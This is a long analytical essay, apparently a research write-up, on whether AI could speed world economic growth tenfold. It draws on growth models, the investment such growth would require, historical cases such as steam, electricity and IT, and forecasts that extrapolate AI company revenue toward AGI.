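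Land and minerals are a possible limit, since AI cannot make more of them. They account for less than 5% of income today. If their share stayed at 5%, full automation could raise capital's share to 95%. By the formula for Zeira's model, growth would then be about 13 times as fast, but it would not accelerate without limit. If natural resources proved much harder to replace, their share would rise and growth would eventually slow.

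*Explosive growth from AI automation* reaches a similar result by considering how a larger workforce improves technology. Doubling the number of workers and machines should roughly double output, and some of the extra output can fund research that makes all of them more productive. For most of history, population grew along with output, and growth gradually sped up. This acceleration ended around 1900, when birth rates fell even as incomes rose, but digital workers could restart it because their numbers can grow with output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate even if doubling all workers and machines raised output by only about 60%. Still, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%, because regulation, scarce inputs or slow automation could prevent it.

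Under full automation, AI companies' revenue as a share of GWP would depend on who owned the machines, so it need not be close to 100% even if the capital share were. A carmaker that buys robots and runs its own AI pays an AI company once, or perhaps never, and keeps the income the robots and AI produce.

### The investment that 30% growth requires

Building machines takes output that people could otherwise consume. If capital wears out at a rate δ each year, investment has to replace what wears out and also add enough for the stock to grow at a rate g. As a share of output, this is

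I/Y = (g + δ) · K/Y,

where I is investment and K/Y is the capital stock measured in years of output. Take a depreciation rate of 5% and a capital stock worth three years of output. Growth of 3% then requires investing 24% of output, which is an ordinary figure. Growth of 30% requires investing 105%, which is impossible.

Output can grow faster than capital for a while if firms make better use of the capital they have. But an economy that invests 30% of its output could sustain 30% growth only if its capital stock fell relative to output, from three years' worth to about ten months' worth. Each dollar of capital would then have to produce three and a half times as much as it does now.

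AI chips have to be more productive still, because they wear out or become obsolete sooner. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year. At that rate, an economy growing 30% a year has to invest 55% of its output if its capital is worth one year's output, and proportionally more or less if its capital is worth more or less. On Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, AI equipment could be productive enough, since a rack that costs $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year. An economy made up entirely of such racks could grow 30% a year by investing about 25–38% of its output. But racks also need chip factories and power stations, and their rents are high partly because computing is scarce.

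Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar calculation for digital workers. They assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that AI software could be equally efficient. Hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 when they wrote. If each machine could replace an average American worker, the economy would grow more than 30% a year by saving about 20% of its output, even with no improvement in technology. Many Western countries have saved that much in the past.

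The cost of a digital worker depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's capacity. Nordhaus put it at around 10^18 operations a second, a thousand times higher. At the same hardware price, a digital worker would cost $15 million. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows at most $150,000, and only if people saved everything they earned. Cheaper chips and better software would have to cut the cost a hundredfold to reach that limit.

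### Automated research and small revenue shares

AI could also speed up growth by doing research while people continued to do most other work. This might happen with little AI revenue, because one good idea can be used everywhere at no extra cost. Also, a developer that uses its own models to design better ones records no sale.

Trammell and Korinek describe technological progress with the formula

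growth of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ / (level of technology)^β.

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When people do the research, technology can keep growing only if the number of researchers keeps growing. When research is automated, better technology raises economic output, which can then pay for more AI researchers.

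If λ is larger than β, this feedback makes growth explode. For the whole economy, a widely used estimate puts λ/β at about one-third. At that value, with a population growing 1% a year, automating research would modestly raise long-run technology growth, from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

The ratio may be higher for AI researchers. One study puts it at three-fifths after adjusting for the fall in researchers' average ability as their numbers grew, which would not happen with copies of the best AI model. The ratio is about 5 for computer chips, unless chip designers benefited greatly from progress in other industries. A 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which implies a ratio above 1 for AI software.

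Even without an explosion, growth could be rapid for a time. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. At Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 each, the hardware for 10 million more would cost $150 billion, or about 0.13% of GWP.

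The hardware needed for a tenfold acceleration depends on λ. If λ is 1, technology grows ten times as fast with ten times the research effort. This would require adding 90 million virtual researchers to the 10 million human ones, and the hardware would cost about $1.4 trillion, or 1.1% of GWP. If λ is 0.5, it takes a hundred times the effort, and the hardware costs about 12% of GWP. These figures cover only the start of the acceleration, since sustaining it would take more researchers as ideas became harder to find. Putting the new ideas to use would also still require investment in machines.

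Other recent work is divided on whether automating research would cause explosive growth. In 2025, Davidson and three co-authors asked whether automating AI research alone would be enough, and worked out the condition when chips and software improve together. Also in 2025, the economist Ben Jones argued that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even if it automated research. According to a 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, limits on running research in parallel could delay a singularity after research is automated. Research may also depend on experience from factories, hospitals and customers, which accumulates only as fast as the economy produces it.

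Trammell and Korinek's results depend on which kind of work AI takes over:

| What AI automates | Growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Keeps accelerating | Falls to zero |
| Production, with natural resources a fixed share of costs | Settles at a higher rate | Falls to zero |
| Research, with weak feedback | Settles at a higher rate | Probably stays above zero |
| Research, with strong feedback | Explodes | Probably stays above zero |
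| Both | Explodes in most cases | Falls to zero |

### The GATE model

Most of these models describe an economy after AI has automated everything. *GATE* (Erdil, Besiroglu, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a simulation from Epoch AI, follows the transition instead. Investment funds chips and research into better chips and algorithms. The resulting computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available to do them. Their output then pays for further investment. Users can change the simulation's assumptions.

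*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do closer to 50–70% of them. Growth is this fast even though the default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6, the same value that limited the gain to 17% in the two-input example. AI only did more of the same work in that example, whereas in GATE it also takes over more kinds of tasks, and the people it replaces move to the tasks that remain.

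Under the task formula, unlimited AI on 30% of tasks can raise the economy's effective labour to at most about 2.5 times its original amount. The limit is 5.8 times at 50% of tasks and 21 times at 70%. If displaced workers could not change tasks, the limits would be 1.7, 2.9 and 6.4 times.

GATE assumes a single planner who chooses investment for the benefit of consumers, so it has no competing firms and does not predict AI companies' revenue. But its elasticity can still be used to calculate what AI would earn in a competitive market. Suppose AI does half of all tasks, people do the other half, and their combined work earns 60% of income.

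| AI's output on each of its tasks, relative to people's output on each of theirs | Effective labour, compared with no AI | AI's share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 times | 30% |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 times | 11% |
| 100 times as much | 5.4 times | 3% |

AI does the same half of the work in every row, but its share of income falls from 30% to 3% as it becomes more abundant. The economy with the smallest AI share has the most effective labour. AI's share could therefore rise during the transition as it took on new tasks, then fall as those tasks became cheap.

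Some of GATE's results are hard to believe. In the default simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of GWP and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of the value of their work. In the same simulation, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

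The developers therefore built three optional additions that make the simulation more conservative. The first makes investors overlook part of the benefit of research, the second makes them unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and the third keeps displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two together reduce initial AI investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%, still far above the real figure.

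Potlogea and Ho say they do not know why the gap is so large. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or they may be too cautious. They may also know something about AI that the model leaves out. GATE does not explicitly model robotics, the time businesses need to adopt new technology, or companies' power to keep prices high. It also leaves out some things that would speed up growth, such as AI's contribution to research outside computing. Potlogea and Ho regard its results as qualitative and conclude that explosive growth is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible.

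### What actual investment implies

Wachter and Wachter work in the other direction, from companies' actual investment to the growth that would justify it. They calculate that AI capital must have become more productive by a factor of about 2.7 for the five technology companies' spending between 2024 and 2027 to break even. They then consider what would happen with zero, one or two further jumps of that size by 2030.

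| Further productivity jumps by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Total gain in GDP | Average addition to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 19% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 39% | 58% | 8.3 points |

Even the last case, which Wachter and Wachter call the "singularity", adds less than a third of the 27 percentage points needed for a tenfold acceleration. The model also makes fast growth easier by adding the AI sector's output to everything else, so the rest of the economy never becomes a bottleneck.

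These shares are not directly comparable with the 0.17% of GWP that AI companies now earn. The model covers the United States, and its AI sector includes the five companies' older cloud computing and other business, so the sector already made up about 3% of output before the boom. The estimates also assume that the companies are right about their investments. If they are overbuilding, as telecommunications companies did in the late 1990s, the productivity gain and the growth are both smaller.

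Wachter and Wachter assume a 4% chance of another jump in each year after 2030, a figure they derive from share prices. Under this assumption, AI's share of output approaches 100% in the very long run, while expected growth approaches only about 7% a year.

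## How large earlier technologies were when growth sped up

Growth models leave AI's share of income during an acceleration uncertain, but there is also historical evidence. Economic historians have estimated how large cotton, steam power, electricity and computing were at various dates and how much each added to growth. We can use these estimates to test whether a technology's share of the economy is a good guide to its effect on growth.

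### World growth since 1500

The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the researcher David Roodman's estimates of past world output to calculate how long output took to double. The table shows some of these doubling times as growth rates.

| Period | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1100–1500 | 539 years | 0.13% |
| 1500–1820 | 223 years | 0.3% |
| 1820–1870 | 83 years | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 33 years | 2.1% |
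| 1962–1977 | 15 years | 4.7% |
| 2000–2019 | 19 years | 3.7% |

Growth was about seven times as fast in 1870–1913 as in 1500–1820, with intermediate growth in the half century between. The *Takeoff speeds report* finds that from 1100 to 1913, each doubling time was between a half and a third of the previous one. A tenfold acceleration would cut the doubling time to about a ninth. The closest precedent may be the agricultural revolution, when the doubling time may have fallen to less than a quarter of its previous length, according to the research group AI Impacts.

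Growth in the table was fastest in 1962–1977, when much of western Europe and East Asia was catching up with the United States. Much of that growth therefore came from the spread of existing technology rather than from a new invention.

The early figures are rough. Nobody kept national accounts in 1500, so historians have to combine estimates of population and average income. If world output in 1500 was 30% higher than Roodman's figure, the doubling time for 1500–1820 was about 300 years instead of 223.

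Even for Britain, where records are much better, historians have revised the figures heavily. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) compares an older estimate, that British output grew 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1830, with newer estimates of 0.6% a year in 1760–80, 1.7% in 1780–1831 and 2.4% in 1831–73. In the newer estimates, the growth rate rose fourfold over roughly 80 years, partly because the workforce was growing. A later review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021), also describes a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off".

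### Cotton and steam in Britain

Cotton, the leading industry of the Industrial Revolution, made up 4–5% of British national income in 1802, according to Spartacus Educational's *Cotton Industry*. *Cotton* (Allen 2014) puts its share at 8% of GDP and 16% of manufacturing jobs by the 1830s. Its sales were larger than its value added because they included the cost of raw cotton, and they came to about 10% of GDP between 1830 and 1860. Cotton's share of the British economy was almost 50 times as large as AI revenue's current share of the world economy.

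Cotton's direct effect on growth was small. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) attributes 26% of the growth in British total factor productivity between 1780 and 1860 to cotton. Total factor productivity grew only 0.51% a year, so cotton contributed about 0.13 percentage points a year. Productivity in the cotton industry rose 1.9% a year, which was fast for the time, but even with sales at 10% of GDP, that adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

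Together, the industries that new technology transformed, including cotton, wool, iron, shipping and railways, made up about 29% of British output. Crafts estimates that they added 0.46 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1860. That is roughly the whole increase in productivity growth compared with 1700–1780, so new technology could account for the change in British growth, but the change was less than half a percentage point a year.

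Steam power had more uses than cotton machinery. Economists call it a general-purpose technology, meaning one that raises productivity throughout the economy. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts such technologies with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers.

The best-known estimate of steam's effect is in Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*. An earlier version with the same title, Crafts (2003), sets out the calculation, which adds two effects. The first comes from giving workers more steam power. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew 5.2% a year and income from steam engines was 1.2% of national income, so this effect added 5.2% × 1.2%, or 0.06 percentage points a year.

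The second effect comes from cheaper steam power. In constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. British industry used 9.66 million horsepower in 1910, so the lower cost saved £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

Crafts did the same calculation for railways, which ran on steam. Together, engines and railways added 0.01 points a year to the growth of output per worker in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–30. Their contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50 and 0.38 in 1850–70, before falling to 0.21 in 1870–1910. Crafts and Woltjer give a higher figure of 0.31 points for the last period, so steam's contribution may not have fallen after 1870.

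James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, 80 to 100 years before steam had its greatest effect. In 1830 steam engines and waterwheels still supplied equal amounts of power, about 160,000 horsepower in total from each source. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. The same work took about 30 pounds of coal with the engines in use before Watt, 12.5 with Watt's, 5 with high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 with the best engines of the early twentieth century.

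The yearly cost of a steam horsepower was the same in 1830 as in 1800 and then fell about 60% over the next 40 years. Zhu found that AI prices fall 40% a year, a rate that produces a 60% drop in less than two years. AI could therefore spread through the economy much faster than steam did, if price is what limits its adoption.

These estimates could be too low, because they omit any gains to steam's users beyond cheaper power. For example, better engines may have allowed factories to grow larger and cluster together. But the main new textile machines first ran on other forms of power, so steam explains little of that progress. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001), even attributing all of cotton's productivity growth between 1830 and 1860 to steam raises its estimated contribution to growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

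They could also be too high, because they count all the output from investment in engines as steam's contribution, although some of that money would otherwise have gone into waterwheels or other useful equipment. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

### Electricity in the United States

Electricity raised growth more than steam did, relative to what its suppliers earned. Crafts puts the output of American electric utilities at 0.9% of the economy between 1899 and 1929, and that of electrical machinery makers at 0.8%. Figures from Crafts and Woltjer imply that the utilities' share was about 1.3% between 1899 and 1941.

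Commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, but the main gains in productivity came about 40 years later. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts. Many factories at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement known as unit drive. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew 0.5% a year between 1899 and 1919 and 5.3% a year in the 1920s.

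The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright compared industries to estimate how much of this acceleration came from electricity. They found that productivity growth had sped up more in industries that had adopted unit drive more widely. Their results imply that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so the effect on the whole economy was about 0.7 points. Crafts added the investment in electrical equipment and the efficiency gains of its suppliers, and arrived at a total of 0.98 points a year for the 1920s.

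Crafts later revised this figure down sharply. Crafts and Woltjer estimate that electricity added 0.10 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in 1899–1919, 0.37 in the 1920s and 0.20 in 1929–41. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of the gains from reorganizing factories, 0.23 points instead of 0.7, and part of it arises because the earlier figure refers to total output rather than output per worker.

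In both estimates, more than 60% of electricity's contribution in the 1920s came from these reorganization gains, which went to factories and their customers rather than to sellers of electricity. This is good evidence that a technology can raise output by more than its suppliers earn. But no one could have predicted from utility sales up to 1919 that factories were about to reorganize.

### Information technology

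By the late 1980s American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity growth remained slow. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in output per hour then rose from 1.6% a year in 1991–95 to 2.7% in 1996–99. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributes about two-thirds of the increase to information technology.

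They multiplied the growth of each kind of equipment by its share of business income, as Crafts later did for steam. In 1991–95, computer hardware earned 1.4% of income and its quantity grew 17.5% a year, which added 0.24 points to output growth. In 1996–99, it earned 1.8% and grew 36% a year, adding 0.62 points. Hardware's share rose by less than a third, but its contribution to growth more than doubled, mainly because firms were adding computers faster.

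Information technology added about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1996–99, twice its contribution in the early 1990s. This includes software, communication equipment and efficiency gains in making computers and their chips.

The contribution later fell again. Crafts and Woltjer report 0.77 percentage points a year for 1974–95, 1.50 for 1995–2004 and 0.64 for 2004–12. Jones found that the industry's share of US value added has stayed within a narrow range since the mid-1980s, so the contribution more than halved between the last two periods while the share changed little.

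Economists at the time disagreed widely about these effects. Estimates of the contribution of computer hardware alone to annual output growth in the late 1990s ranged from minus 0.27 to 0.82 percentage points. Michael Kiley, who produced the negative estimate, assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work, so the losses exceed the gains until the investment boom ends. Oliner and Sichel thought this exaggerated the disruption. Robert Gordon accepted that computer makers had become more productive but argued that their customers' growing use of computers had not sped up growth.

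Online sales are another example of fast-growing revenue that added little output. Oliner and Sichel considered $135 billion of online sales, equal to about 2% of the output of American business outside farming. Most of these sales replaced ordinary ones, so the economy gained only the savings in selling costs. Oliner and Sichel assumed a saving of 10%, which came to $15 billion, or about 11 cents of extra output per dollar of online sales. Spread over four years, this added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

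That ratio would be too low for AI companies, because most of the $135 billion paid for the goods themselves rather than the technology used to sell them. But it would apply reasonably well to an AI shopping assistant whose developer counted the full price of everything sold through it as revenue.

### Industries that grew without speeding up the economy

British railways show that a technology's revenue can keep rising after its effect on growth has faded. Their receipts averaged 4% of GDP in 1850–70 and 6% in 1870–1910. Over the same periods, Crafts estimates that their contribution to productivity growth fell from 0.26 percentage points a year to 0.07. Companies had built most of the main lines by 1870, so railway capital per worker grew only 0.4% a year afterwards, compared with 5.9% before. Passengers and shippers kept paying to use the network, but most of the increase in output from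 building it had already happened.

Health care in the United States is a larger example. Spending on it rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to about 18% in 2024, well above the 14% share at which AI would bring 30% growth if its output tripled in a year. Yet American productivity growth was slower for most of this period than before it. According to Crafts and Woltjer, output per hour grew 3.3% a year between 1948 and 1973, 1.5% between 1973 and 1989, and 2.3% in the 1990s.

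Health care spending grew only about two percentage points a year faster than GDP. Its share of GDP averaged around 11%, so even if all the extra growth had been real output, it would have added only about 0.2 points a year to economic growth. The effect was smaller than that, because some of the spending went to higher prices and much of it replaced other purchases. GDP leaves out much of the value of longer and healthier lives, so health care may have done people far more good than its effect on growth indicates.

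AI revenue could follow a similar course if customers spent more on AI each year mainly because it took over work that other firms used to sell.

### Size and growth contribution compared

The table collects the estimates, but its shares are not strictly comparable. For steam engines and information technology, they measure the income the equipment earned. For railways and electricity, they measure the suppliers' receipts or output. For cotton and the new industries as a group, they are shares of GDP.

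| Technology or industry | Period | Share of the national economy | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, Britain | 1780–1860 | 8% in the 1830s | 0.13 |
| All new industries, Britain | 1780–1860 | 29% | 0.46 |
| Steam engines, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| Steam engines, Britain | 1850–70 | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| Railways, Britain | 1850–70 | 4% | 0.26 |
| Railways, Britain | 1870–1910 | 6% | 0.07 |
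| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 1.7% | 0.37–0.98 |
| Information technology, US | 1991–95 | 5.3% | 0.69 |
| Information technology, US | 1996–99 | 6.3% | 1.41 |
| Health care, US | 1960–2024 | 5% rising to 18% | Less than 0.2 from its rising share |

The largest contribution in the table, 1.41 points, is about a nineteenth of the 27 points required for a tenfold acceleration. This figure covers only the United States, so the contribution to world growth was smaller. Larger shares also don't reliably go with larger contributions. Electricity added more to growth than cotton did, though its share was about a fifth of cotton's.

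If AI added as much to growth, relative to its size, as electricity did in the 1920s, it would have to make up 47% of the world economy to add 27 percentage points to growth on the higher estimate. On the lower estimate it would have to make up 124%, which is impossible. The same calculation for information technology in the late 1990s gives 120%, which is also impossible.

AI could speed up growth with a smaller share of the economy only if it grew much faster than these technologies or brought its users larger gains per dollar. Faster growth is plausible, at least for a time. The electrical equipment in American factories grew about 8% a year in the 1920s and the stock of computers grew 36% a year in the late 1990s, while AI revenue has grown several-fold a year since 2023. But AI revenue started from almost nothing, and cotton, railways and computers all grew fastest while they were small.

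The delay between invention and effect has also shortened. It was 80 to 100 years for steam and about 40 for electricity. Information technology was already adding more to growth in 1974–95 than steam did at its peak, although the microchip dated only from 1959. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected even more from computers so soon. Kishtainy expects AI to affect productivity faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict. But three technologies are too few to establish a trend. Better statistics also explain part of the difference, because statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality but had no quality-adjusted price index for steam engines.

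More fundamentally, none of these technologies could replace human labour in general. Power looms ruined hand-loom weavers, but factories still needed people to run the machines, and new technologies created jobs for engineers, telephone operators and programmers. The supply of workers therefore still limited output. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies very gradually, but that AI could be revolutionary if it eventually replaces human labour. The historical record is therefore a better guide to AI that takes over some tasks than to AI that takes over nearly all of them.

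AI could also raise growth by speeding up research, while earning little revenue at first. The Industrial Revolution offers a parallel. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than rapid short-run productivity growth. Much of its effect therefore came from later technologies, long after cotton's share of the British economy had peaked.

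## Whether rising AI revenue shows that transformative AI is near

Cotton, steam and computers left people doing most of the world's work. Some forecasters expect AI to go much further, and they treat its fast-growing revenue as evidence that transformative AI is only a few years away. To reach the growth definition, their argument needs three premises:

1. AI revenue will keep growing at about its recent pace.
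2. AI revenue can come near a large share of GWP only if AI can do most valuable work.
3. AI that can do most valuable work would raise world growth about tenfold.

The forecasters are predicting when AI will reach some level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. They mostly don't address whether that ability would lead to faster economic growth.

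### Three revenue thresholds

In early 2026 the AI forecaster Thomas Larsen used Anthropic's revenue growth to estimate when AGI would arrive. The company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. Larsen guessed that the leading AI company would have annual revenue between $100 billion and $10 trillion when AGI arrived. If the trend continued, Anthropic would enter that range at the end of 2026 and leave it at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates. By AGI, Larsen meant AI so useful for AI research that losing it would slow the work more than losing the human researchers would.

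The top of the revenue range is 100 times the bottom, so revenue growing tenfold each year would cross it in two years. Crossing it would take a little over four years if revenue tripled each year, and almost seven if it doubled. Nobody knows how much revenue would come with AGI, and the forecast looks precise only because growth is so fast.

Larsen chose $10 trillion as the upper end because a single company with that much revenue would probably mean an AI industry worth 50–100% of GWP. But Anthropic now earns about 40% of AI revenue, which suggests that $10 trillion for Anthropic would mean about $25 trillion for the industry, or a fifth of GWP. Work that AI cannot do could then make up more of the economy.

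The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the simpler method of extending the revenue trend until AI makes up most of the world economy. Leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year at the time, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, called this a decent proxy for when AGI will arrive, though he trusted it less than the project's own method of extrapolating test results. Another co-author objected that the result depends on the company chosen, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's revenues give different dates.

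In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) derived a threshold from wages. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of GWP, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because remote work accounts for a smaller share of wages in most other countries. Nvidia's revenue, which reflects chip purchases by AI developers, technology companies and others, would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially.

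However, $20 trillion is what people earn for this work, and AI companies might charge much less. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. Dario Amodei has calculated that if a company supplied labour at 20% of its human cost and won a quarter of the market, it could earn $3 trillion a year. The whole market would then be worth $12 trillion a year, so AI could do all the work people do now without its revenue reaching Erdil's threshold. Amodei does expect customers to buy more labour once it is cheaper, which would raise the total.

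| Forecaster | Revenue threshold | Share of a $120 trillion GWP | What the threshold stands for | Date if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | $100 billion to $10 trillion, for the leading company | 0.08–8% | AI matters more to AI research than people do | End of 2026 to end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | About $100 trillion, for the leading companies together | 83% | AGI | Around the end of 2031 |
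| Erdil | $20 trillion, with Nvidia's revenue as the guide | 17% | AI does all remote work | 2032–33 |

All three thresholds stand for what AI can do or what work it has taken over. None of them is a growth rate, so even a correct forecast of the date would not establish how fast the world economy would be growing then.

### Whether revenue will keep growing this fast

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has at least tripled every year since the start of 2024. According to You and Bye, if that revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this calculation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. They argue that within six years, either growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

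On the same path, a tenfold acceleration would begin sooner. By the accounting rule, world growth reaches 30% when AI output triples in a year from 14% of GWP, or about $16 trillion. Revenue that tripled every year from today's $200 billion would reach $16 trillion in about four years. This assumes that prices stay constant and that AI sales don't replace other output.

World growth of about 3% and AI revenue that triples each year cannot both continue for long. The growth trend has lasted for decades and the revenue trend for about four years, which is a reason to expect the growth trend to outlast the revenue trend. But AI that could do most work would be a good reason for world growth to speed up, and neither trend shows whether such AI is coming.

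Erdil expected revenue growth to slow, partly because it had slowed for internet companies. By his figures, their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, and then grew about ten times more slowly. It is still below $10 trillion and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's growth rate was also falling when Erdil wrote. Its annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

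Erdil thought a straight line was too pessimistic and instead assumed that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. The table applies this rule to the generative AI industry, starting from today's revenue of $200 billion and treating growth as continuous.

| Growth at the start | Time to reach $20 trillion without a slowdown | Time if growth falls 30% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
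| Revenue triples in a year | 4 years | 17 years |
| Revenue doubles in a year | 7 years | 27 years |

So a modest slowdown adds more than a decade. Erdil's own median estimate was that all remote work would be automated in about 20 years, and he gave only around a 30% chance of this happening within ten.

So far, AI developers' revenue has not followed Erdil's rule. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has doubled about six times since the start of 2024, so by the rule its growth rate should have fallen to about an eighth of what it was that year. Even at the slower pace since August 2026, the rate is about two-thirds of what it was in 2024. In a 2025 podcast with Barnett, Erdil had already admitted that he was too pessimistic in 2023, when he predicted that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year within ten years. By the time of the podcast, he expected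 them to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and he called this a more informative surprise than AI's progress in mathematics. Anthropic's run rate passed $30 billion in 2026.

Anthropic also outgrew its own forecast. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had projected growth of fourfold or less for 2026, while OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold between the start of the year and the end of October, and OpenAI's grew about 2.4-fold by the end of November. Nearly all the growth beyond the two companies' forecasts therefore came from Anthropic, which may have won some of its customers from OpenAI.

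If Anthropic kept growing at October's monthly rate of 14% for two more months, it would reach about $105 billion at the end of 2026, almost exactly on Larsen's trend. But much of the year's growth came early. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again, and growth has slowed further since August.

This slowdown could be temporary. Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to about sevenfold a year after July 2025, but the company's revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter. But AI's growth in 2026 did not refute the comparison with the internet, because by Erdil's figures, internet companies were earning four times what the AI industry earns now when their growth collapsed.

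In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) puts the burden of proof on people who expect a dramatic slowdown. Yarrow Bouchard replied that a trend is no guide to the future unless we know what causes it. A driver who extrapolated a car's acceleration indefinitely would expect the car to exceed the speed of light.

Two causes of AI revenue growth that You and Bye consider are better models and the spread of existing ones to more customers. Growth from spread alone slows after a few years, once most people who want a product have it. ChatGPT's launch helped raise OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have produced a similar burst in 2026. Fast growth could continue if each advance in AI opens a new market, but nobody knows how many such advances remain.

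The supply of chips also limits revenue. When Erdil wrote, the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each Nvidia H100 chip's worth of computing power, and this had not risen since ChatGPT's launch. At that rate, $20 trillion in revenue would require the equivalent of two billion H100s, when the world had a few million. But companies can also earn more from each chip. In a reply to Larsen, one writer noted that Anthropic's computing power would only about triple in the following year, so tenfold revenue growth would require more than three times as much revenue per unit of computing power. The writer doubted the trend for this reason, but later admitted being surprised by how fast Anthropic grew in early 2026. Chips therefore limit revenue less than the calculation suggests, but revenue per chip cannot triple every year for long unless each chip does far more valuable work.

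### Whether trillions in revenue would require AGI

One critic thought Larsen's argument was circular because it used a revenue forecast as evidence for AGI when the forecast could only come true if AGI arrived. The critic compared it to arguing that a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks will soon be larger than a house, and must therefore be a mutant, because only a mutant could grow that large.

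If a company cannot earn $10 trillion in 2029 without AGI, then that revenue is no more likely than AGI by 2029. Someone who gives AGI by then a 5% chance must give the revenue 5% or less, and extrapolating the revenue trend does not change either probability.

A defender replied that puppies are known to stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy. That potential makes enormous revenue possible, but does not show that current AI is on the way to it. Another participant suggested dropping the word "AGI" from Larsen's argument, which would make it a prediction that, at current growth rates, Anthropic's models will take over large parts of the economy within a couple of years. The critic accepted this version.

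Revenue that companies have already earned can still count as evidence. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most valuable work by 2030. The forecaster also thought a rise in revenue to $130 billion by the autumn was three times as likely if such AI was coming as if it was not. The rise would then change the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, raising the probability to 25%. If the forecaster instead thought that useful but limited AI would sell just as well, the probability would stay at 10%.

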